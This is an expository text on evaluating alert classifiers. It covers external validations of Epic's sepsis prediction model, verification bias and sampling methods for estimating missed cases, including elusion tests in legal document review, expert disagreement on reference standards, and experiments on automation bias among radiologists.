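*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The study identified sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a worsening score for organ failure. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point in the hospital stay in 2,253 of these, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 31.4%. Sepsis began within six hours after the alert, the window that Epic recommends, in only 550, for a PPV of 7.6%.

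Sensitivity fell from 41.5% to 14.7% with the shorter, six-hour window, and even 14.7% overstates the model's performance. The six-hour calculation counts the 1,703 septic patients whose alert came at the wrong time as patients without sepsis. If they are counted as septic, the model gave a timely warning for 550 of 5,433 septic patients, or 10.1%.

The Houston researchers also simulated a random alert and concluded that its specificity and NPV were similar to those of Epic's alert. This similarity is only weak evidence against Epic's alert, because when sepsis is rare, any alert that appears in 5% of visits has a specificity of about 95%. The two alerts differ much more in PPV, which was 7.6% for Epic's and 0.41% for the random one.

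### Three counts of one set of scores

Epic replaced the first model with a set of decision trees that uses 66 facts about the patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this second version on 31,951 hospitalizations, including emergency visits, at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran in silent mode, so staff never saw its scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalizations, or 3.3%. The researchers set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and analysed the same scores in three ways.

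| Method | Score tested | AUC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | Highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was no sepsis | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | Every hour, the highest score of the past 2 hours, checked against sepsis in the next 8 | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, with muting | The same, but with alerts silenced for 8 hours after each one | 0.53 | – | – |

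The model also had a per-patient sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6%. A hospital might reasonably buy the model if it saw only the first row, but would conclude from the last row alone that it was hardly better than guessing.

Counting per patient and counting per prediction can give different PPVs, as an invented example with two patients shows. Ann develops sepsis 40 hours after admission. Her score is above the threshold at ten hourly checks, from hour 10 to hour 19, and at four more from hour 36 to hour 39. Bob never develops sepsis, but his score is above the threshold at six checks. Counting per patient gives one true alert (Ann) and one false alert (Bob), so the PPV is 50%. Counting per prediction gives 20 alerts, and only Ann's last four are correct, because her sepsis is still more than 20 hours away at the first ten. The PPV is therefore 4 out of 20, or 20%.

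The per-patient count ignores Ann's ten early alerts because the tester knows when her sepsis began and looks only at the eight hours before it. Ann's nurse does not know when sepsis will begin and has to deal with the early alerts as they come. For Bob, the tester instead takes the highest score from his whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues therefore argue that sensitivity and specificity each make sense separately in this count, but that an AUC that combines them does not match any decision a clinician faces.

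Length of stay also matters. In Boston, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. A patient who goes home after a few hours has few chances to set off a false alert. But for patients without sepsis, the count is based on the highest score from the whole stay, which should make false alerts easier to find than searching eight hours would. Tuttle and colleagues judge that, on balance, this makes the model look better than it is.

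The per-prediction AUC may have been low partly because it was an average of separate AUCs for each hour after admission, so each patient was compared only with others at the same stage. In Boston, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and the scores were also highest early, with 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reaching the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An AUC that pools all hours counts it in the model's favor when new arrivals score higher than patients on their third day, which an average of hourly AUCs does not. Which method is fairer depends on whether staff need a computer to identify new arrivals as being at greater risk.

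### What muting does

Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a while to reduce interruptions, but this can also silence useful alerts. Suppose a patient sets off a false alert nine hours before her sepsis begins. With an eight-hour mute, she can't trigger another until an hour before onset, however high her score climbs. Patients who develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, and the mute then suppresses the later alerts that matter. Tuttle and colleagues think this is why the AUC fell to 0.53.

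The AUC of 0.53 may exaggerate the harm of muting alerts. If a correct alert appears seven hours before sepsis, the nurse has already been warned and loses little when repeat alerts are muted. But if the test counts the muted hours as hours without an alert, it treats each one as a miss. The AUC would then partly measure how often the screen repeats alerts. A better measure of a muted system might be the share of septic patients for whom staff saw at least one alert within the window, alongside the total number of alerts they saw.

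*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, at four American health systems. There were far fewer alerts, but their positive predictive value (PPV) was still low. The paper notes that silencing alerts cannot make them more accurate.

### Why other tests of version 2 look better

The per-patient results from Boston are consistent with those from elsewhere, but the per-prediction AUC is not. The table shows the range across the four health systems, with the threshold at each set so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

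| Count at the four health systems | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Per hospitalization | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% |
| Per prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| Per prediction, sepsis at any time in the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% |

The AUC of 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues measured is the exception. They cite another validation, of a locally trained version, in which the AUC was 0.89 per hospitalization and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window.

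One likely reason is that all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, whereas Boston tested it as supplied. The four systems also followed Epic's advice to discard scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. They excluded patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count, between 9.8% and 30.1% of all septic cases. A hospital that installs the model will get no reliable warning about these patients. The hourly averaging in Boston may explain some of the remaining gap. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

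The AUCs range from poor to good, but the disagreement matters less than it seems to for the staff who receive the alerts, because an alert at any of these hospitals is very unlikely to mean sepsis in the next few hours. Boston's PPV was 4%, similar to the four systems' 2–4% with a four-hour window and 3–5% with a twelve-hour window. To find one patient about to develop sepsis, staff would have to deal with about 25 alerts in Boston and 21 to 35 at the four systems with the twelve-hour window.

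The PPV rises again in the last row of the table, where an alert counts as correct no matter how early it comes. This figure suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, but a nurse deciding whether to interrupt her work needs the four-hour or twelve-hour figure.

### Scores that follow the clinician

A model can do well on past records by relying on what clinicians have already done. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that takes antibiotics as an input will raise the patient's score. The prediction may well be correct, but it comes after the doctor already suspected sepsis. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

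Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1 depended on it. They analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and calculated the results three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
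| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the septic cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before the first such order, the PPV was about the same as the prevalence, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient.

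Leakage is one possible explanation for the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Another is that patients have fewer test results early in their stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate the two, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This comparison suggests that more than half of the fall in Epic's AUC would have happened without leakage, and only the rest points to a dependence on clinicians' orders. But the reason hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts, because version 1 did no better than chance at the time when a warning would have told clinicians something new.

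Version 2 does much better on this point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* repeated its analysis with onset moved back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUC per hospitalization fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Counting per hospitalization makes a model look better, but Kamran and colleagues' 0.47 was calculated the same way, so the improvement is probably real.

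### Definitions and records that the alerts have changed

Doctors still disagree on how to define sepsis, so anyone testing a sepsis model has to choose a definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compared three. With an eight-hour window, the AUC per prediction was 0.86 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.84 under Sepsis-3, and lower under the CDC's surveillance definition. At least for that model, these differences are much smaller than those from the choice of scores or unit. The definition matters more when a vendor chooses one that ties the outcome to what clinicians did, as Epic did for version 1.

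Sepsis-3 does not entirely avoid this problem. Researchers who apply it to records usually infer a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. They therefore don't count a patient as septic if nobody suspected or treated her infection, and they don't count the model's failure to flag her as an error.

If staff can see the alerts, the alerts may also change who counts as septic. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 alerts are correct. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 more patients, who have no infection but whose organ function is getting worse for other reasons. 150 alerts will now count as correct, and the PPV will rise from 10% to 15% although the model has not improved. Alerts can also lower the PPV. If an alert leads to treatment that stops an infection before any organ fails, the tester will find no sepsis and count the alert as false.

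Both the Houston study and the study of four health systems used records from hospitals where alerts were live. In the second study, the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched from version 1 to version 2, so the comparison can rule out a large new effect from version 2. But version 1 had also been triggering alerts, so the records from before the switch could have been distorted in the same way, and the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

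In the two Michigan studies, live alerts seem to have made little difference to the AUC. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out hospitalizations in which the model could have triggered a live alert, while their own study kept them in. The AUC before onset was 0.63 in the 2021 study and 0.62 in theirs. This result may not hold at hospitals whose staff responded to alerts more often.

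Silent mode avoids the problem for the model under test, which is a strength of the Boston study. However, silent mode is not always practical. The four health systems would have liked to run both versions silently, but they already relied on the alerts for patient care.

### Why a result may not carry over

A classifier's results at one hospital are a poor guide to its results at another. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 cases, and got an AUC of 0.65. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99.7%, so the pooled AUC does not show how well the classifier works at any particular hospital.

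Some of the differences between hospitals seem to reflect how sick their patients are. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Version 2 had its highest AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients, and its lowest, 0.82, at the University of Michigan, a specialist referral centre. Patients at referral centres are sicker on average and more often develop sepsis after days in hospital, which seems harder to predict than an infection they arrive with. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found a similar pattern across departments, with an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

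Even the alert threshold does not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed to set it at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

These differences can outweigh the effect of prevalence, which usually makes PPV lower where sepsis is rarer. After exclusions, 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, compared with 4.1% of Michigan's, yet the PPV was 20% at MetroHealth and 13% at Michigan. The model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth but 83% at Michigan, so it raised many more false alerts at Michigan.

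The same thing happened between age groups in Boston:

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The model's overall sensitivity of 62% does not show how its errors differed by age. An alert was less likely to be correct in the oldest group than in the youngest, even though sepsis was ten times as common, because the model flagged nearly a third of the older patients who never developed it. In the youngest group, the model rarely raised a false alert but missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 54 cases.

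In the worst case, a model that works in one place is useless in another. Yadgarov, Rebrova and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*, trained a model on patients with long stays in a Russian intensive care unit. Its AUC there was 0.82, but this figure is somewhat inflated because it includes patients used to train it. On Russian patients set aside for testing, the AUC was 0.75. Among acutely ill patients in an American hospital, it was 0.47.

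A hospital's own results can go out of date too, as patients, staff habits and record-keeping change. This change, called drift, is hard to detect when the outcome is rare. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) followed a different sepsis alert in a Utah emergency department for 15 months. Trained reviewers confirmed the diagnosis by reading patients' charts, which is slower than using an automatic rule but depends less on what clinicians ordered. They reviewed only patients who went straight to intensive care, so milder cases weren't counted.

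The monthly sensitivity in Utah ranged from 64% to 89%, with only 17 to 29 septic patients each month. With so few patients, a classifier with a constant sensitivity of 76%, the average for the whole period, would often vary that much by chance. The monthly AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. The study therefore gives no real sign of drift, but a hospital with so few cases might take a long time to notice any. Even with all 352 cases from the 15 months, the margin of error on the sensitivity is more than four percentage points in each direction.

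### Warning time and benefit

A correct alert helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. In Houston, half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. In Boston, Version 2 gave a median warning of two hours for the 650 cases it caught. For the other 399, Tuttle and colleagues report a score above 25 at onset, which is too late for a prediction.

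The median time between a correct alert and sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems. More warning is not always better. At Oregon Health & Science University, which had the longest median, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis. Staff who examined the patient at once and found nothing wrong would probably have considered such an alert false, and arguably they would have been right.

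Past records can't settle whether earlier warnings would have helped anyone. Wong and colleagues came closest to an answer by checking whether the septic patients had received antibiotics in time. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 had. An alert could have helped the remaining 183 the most, and they make up about one in 38 of all the hospitalizations the model flagged.

The records do not show whether a doctor who saw those 183 alerts would have acted on them, or whether the patients would have recovered faster. They also omit the downsides, such as unnecessary antibiotics for some of the 6,128 patients with false alerts and the time staff would have spent on those alerts. Finding out requires data on live alerts and what followed. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) cite such data for a different sepsis alert, TREWS, in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.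 Neither the Houston study nor the one at four health systems measured whether patients did better because of the alerts.

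## Estimating how many cases a classifier misses

The example classifier's sensitivity can be calculated as 80% only because the example specifies that 1,000 of the 100,000 cases are risky. An organisation using a real classifier would investigate the 5,750 alerts and learn that 800 are true. Nobody would investigate the other 94,250 cases, so the 200 misses would never appear in its records. The organisation could calculate the classifier's PPV accurately but not its sensitivity.

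### Why ordinary records hide the misses

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks whether that result was right. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme. Doctors scan 500 patients and find something abnormal in 100. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

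But those five cancers came from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. If the other nine tenths had cancer at the same rate, the scan missed 50 cancers in total. By the same reasoning, the 100 abnormal scans include about 67 cancers. The corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and the specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

This correction assumes that doctors did not pick the 40 patients because of worrying symptoms. If they did, the scan missed fewer than 50 cancers. The result also depends heavily on a few patients. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. A real study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

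Verification bias also affects research on policing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines three studies of a method that officers use to judge whether someone has taken drugs. In two of them, researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation.

Sometimes a person's decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant would skip his court date only if she releases him. Similarly, in child protection, no caseworker visits when a call screener rejects a report, so a child who is being harmed may look the same in the records as a safe one unless someone calls again.

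Selective labels, which exist only for the cases someone chose to test, can make a useless model look good. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among the far more numerous untested patients, their AUC for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

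The researchers attribute the fall to the fact that doctors rarely send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation unless something else, such as her symptoms, alarms them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of danger, and a model trained only on those patients will score it as one. The two AUCs are for different outcomes, which might explain some of the fall. But models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same outcome in the same untested patients, so it was predictable from an ECG.

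Statistical corrections usually give extra weight to checked cases that resemble unchecked ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this fails when some kinds of case are never checked, because there is nothing to weight. It also fails if the decision to check a case depended on something nobody recorded, such as the tone of a caller's voice. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results instead of a single estimate.

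Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases most defendants, so an evaluator knows most of the outcomes in that judge's cases and can check which of those defendants a classifier would have detained. The method gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail.

### Checking a random sample

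An organisation can estimate its misses directly by checking some of the cases without alerts:

1. List every case from a given period that raised no alert.
2. Choose the sample with random numbers, so that nobody's hunches affect it.
3. Investigate each chosen case as thoroughly as an alert.
4. Multiply the share found to be risky by the number of cases on the list.

Suppose staff check 1,500 of the 94,250 cases and find three risky ones. The estimated number of misses is 94,250 × 3 ÷ 1,500, or about 190. The estimated sensitivity is 800 ÷ (800 + 190), or 81%, close to the true 80%.

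The closeness is partly luck, because another sample of 1,500 could easily have contained one risky case or six. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which means that average counts anywhere in this range are reasonably compatible with finding three. Multiplying both ends by 94,250 ÷ 1,500 gives between 39 and 551 misses, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 95%. A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly:

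| Cases checked | Risky cases found | Range for misses | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 39–551 | 59–95% |
| 6,000 | 12 | 97–329 | 71–89% |
| 15,000 | 30 | 127–269 | 75–86% |

Staff have to check four times as many cases to halve the width of the range. The last row requires nearly three times as many investigations as the alerts do.

Even if staff find no risky cases in the sample, there may be some among the other unflagged cases. If a share p of the unflagged cases is risky, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If staff checked 1,500 cases and found none that were risky, the organisation could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of unflagged cases are risky. That still allows up to about 190 misses and a sensitivity as low as 81%. To show with the same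 confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, staff would have to check about 6,700 cases and find no risky ones.

If misses cluster just below the alert threshold, staff can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily there. Suppose 9,250 of the unflagged cases score just below the threshold and include 150 of the 200 misses, while the other 85,000 include 50. If staff split their 1,500 checks equally between the two groups, each risky case they find near the threshold counts as about 12 misses (9,250 ÷ 750), and each one among the lower scores counts as about 113 (85,000 ÷ 750). The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth, drops from about 110 misses to about 85.

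Concentrating too many checks near the threshold makes the estimate less precise. With 1,400 checks there and 100 elsewhere, staff would find more risky cases, but the standard error would rise to about 210, and a single risky case found among the low scores would add 850 to the estimate.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers use the same calculation to check whether a search has missed documents. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and software often helps to select them from millions of files. An elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded files to estimate what share should have been selected. The plaintiffs in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* asked for such a sample. The defendants offered to discuss further searches only if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain kinds of document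 were missing, which is hard to establish without seeing the discarded files.

A low elusion rate can be as misleading as a high negative predictive value. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for lawyers, describes a lawsuit over hip implants in which sampling showed that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the discarded documents were relevant. Those percentages amounted to between 85,800 and 207,480 documents, out of an estimated total of 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones, but the judge concluded that searching the discards would turn up a "comparatively modest number" of documents. The guide therefore recommends comparing the number of relevant documents found with the number missed.

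Sample sizes can mislead in a similar way. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points. But 2% of the 94,250 unflagged cases would be 1,885 misses, more than nine times the true number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes quoting such margins because it implies equally precise estimates of recall, the lawyers' term for sensitivity. If staff checked 2,399 unflagged cases and found five risky ones, sensitivity could still be between 64% and 93%.

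An elusion test also does not detect human reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at an e-discovery company, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software discards the rest unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, which gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that only 225,000 of those marked relevant are relevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are too. The true recall is therefore 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or about 37%.

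The same thing happens when a reviewer dismisses alerts. The reviewer who confirms 90% of the example classifier's true alerts acts on 720 risky cases and dismisses 80. An elusion test samples only unflagged cases, so even if it correctly estimated the 200 misses among them, the calculated sensitivity after review would be 720 ÷ 920, or 78%. The real figure is 720 ÷ 1,000, or 72%. To correct this, an organisation must also sample the dismissed alerts.

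A recent comparison suggests that an elusion test can greatly overstate recall. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that in June 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. One method combined software with a team of 24 reviewers. According to ACEDS, an elusion test estimated that method's recall at 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the method had classified each document, and this gave an estimate of 64%. Some courts require more than an elusion test. In April 2025 the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices ordered the defendant to sample both the documents that reviewers had read and those they had not.

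### Silent runs, withheld alerts and planted cases

Before switching on a classifier's alerts, an organisation can run it in silent mode and apply the reference standard to every case, as the Boston researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. Checking every case avoids the uncertainty of sampling unflagged ones. This works best when the outcome becomes visible without anyone looking for it, such as a death. A silent run on calls to a child-protection hotline would not reveal what happens to children whom no caseworker visits.

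Once alerts are live, they may prevent anyone from learning whether they were correct. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studied models that flag blood tests with predictable results so that doctors can skip them. If a doctor follows the alert, the test never happens. The remaining results come from the cases that were hardest for the model to predict. In simulations, this made the AUC look up to 20% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model.

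Corbin and colleagues propose withholding alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, each withheld case counts 20 times in the calculation. This weighting recovered the true AUC in their simulations. Withholding alerts is easy to defend when it leads to an extra blood test, but keeping one in twenty sepsis alerts from a nurse would be much harder to justify.

Evaluators can also plant cases they know are risky and count how many the classifier flags. (Planted cases can test reviewers too.) If the classifier flags 160 of 200, its estimated sensitivity for such cases is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. Random checks of 15,000 unflagged cases gave a similarly narrow range. But the result from planted cases applies only to real cases that resemble them, and an invented threat may be much more obvious than a real one.

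The same caution applies to an enriched test set, one to which evaluators have added risky cases. Adding them does not in itself distort measured sensitivity, but favoring easy or hard cases does. In a separate simulation, Corbin and colleagues made risky cases twice as likely as harmless ones to enter the test, and measured sensitivity stayed at its true value of 75%. It rose to 85% when easy cases were more likely to enter and fell to 63% when hard cases were more likely to enter.

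Test sets often contain too many easy cases because evaluators collect risky cases from records, where they find only those that somebody noticed. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 risky cases in the example are obvious and 400 are subtle. The classifier catches 570 of the obvious cases (95%) and 230 of the subtle ones (57.5%), for a sensitivity of 80%. If 90% of the risky cases in a test set are obvious, the classifier's measured sensitivity will be about 91%.

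### When experts disagree about what is risky

All these methods need someone to decide which cases are truly risky, and experts often disagree. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that learned from past records how doctors usually treat patients after heart surgery. It raised an alert when a decision was unusual, such as not reordering a patient's thyroid medicine. Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, judged 222 of its alerts, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

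By this rule, 55% of the alerts were true. The rate rose from 25% for the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% for the highest, and was higher for missing laboratory tests (66%) than for missing medicines (40%). Because the researchers chose more high-scoring alerts for review, a hospital using the system might see a lower overall rate. The doctors judged no cases without alerts, so the study cannot show how many bad decisions the system missed.

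Any two doctors in the same group agreed on the usefulness of between 59% and 80% of the alerts they judged. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much agreement remains after allowing for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two doctors each find 55% of alerts useful, they will agree on 50.5% of them by chance (0.55² + 0.45²). If they actually agree on 64%, kappa is 0.135 ÷ 0.495, or 0.27. In the study, kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, so whether an alert counted as true could depend on which doctors judged it.

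Errors in the reference standard can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. Suppose that experts judge all 100,000 cases in the example. If they recognise 90% of the risky cases but wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as risky, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier would look worse than it is. If their only mistake is to overlook 100 of the 200 risky cases that the classifier missed, it would look better.

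| Reference standard | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 13.9% |
| Experts with unrelated errors | 41% | 13.4% |
| Experts who share half the classifier's misses | 89% | 13.9% |

If the experts' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured sensitivity falls by half. The experts wrongly label 990 harmless cases as risky, almost as many as there are truly risky cases, and most of these count as misses because the classifier correctly ignores them. The classifier looks better than it is if the experts overlook the same risky cases it does, which seems likely when they read only the record from which it calculated its score.

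Random checks of unflagged cases are especially sensitive to experts mislabeling harmless cases as risky. If an expert makes this mistake in just one of every 500 harmless cases, the sample of 1,500 will yield about three false finds on top of the three real ones. The estimate of misses doubles to about 380, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 68%. Since there are so few finds, a second expert can re-examine all of them with little work.

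Checking the unflagged cases less thoroughly than the alerts causes a different error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Experts may also judge a case differently if they know whether it raised an alert. An organisation can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged cases and having the experts judge each one without seeing the classifier's output.

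## Experiments that show reviewers wrong alerts

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong alert may have deferred to the classifier, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. Ordinary records rarely show which. Researchers can tell these apart by giving people cases with known answers, showing them wrong AI output on some cases, and checking whether they do worse than they would alone.

### How the experiments work

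The usual design has three steps:

1. Readers judge a set of cases without AI.
2. After a break of several weeks, which gives them time to forget the cases, they judge the same cases with AI output, some of it wrong.
3. Researchers count how often a reader who was right the first time saw wrong output and then gave a wrong answer.

An improvement in average accuracy can hide these changes. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But one kind of genetic test works only if tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. In 67 of 560 readings, participants changed their answer on whether the sample met this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and gave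 up a correct answer in 38.

Those 38 readings give the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report, similar to the 6% to 11% they cite from other medical fields. The rate is hard to interpret because this error could not occur in many of the 560 readings, either because the AI was right or because the participant had been wrong from the start. If only 140 readings allowed the error, participants made it in 27% of them. But some of the 38 changes would have happened without the AI, because people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. A group that read the images twice unaided would have shown how many.

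Skitka and Mosier, who did the early work on automation bias in flight simulation, used a separate comparison group. In the experiment from Skitka's report to NASA, that group was students without a monitoring aid, and all participants could check reliable gauges for the right answer. Medical experiments seldom include such a reliable source. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may have looked carefully at an ambiguous image and used the suggestion to resolve her doubt.

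### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

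These falls probably exaggerate the harm, because correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists reach 80%. Their accuracy without any suggestion would be a fairer baseline. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong output from decision aids made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely on average. The effect was much larger in Dratsch's experiment, where wrong answers from inexperienced radiologists became about four times as common.

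The experiment also shows why researchers should report results for wrong suggestions separately. Across the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If only two suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, it would have been 77%.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The study used real mistakes made by a commercial program already in use at the clinic that supplied the scans. On ten scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Without the AI, the three inexperienced radiologists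 were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spot the AI had marked. With it, they were certain in only seven. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested a display closer to an unexplained alert. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk as a percentage and a short statement of what it implied. Every case had one version with a reasonable estimate and another with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were further along and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

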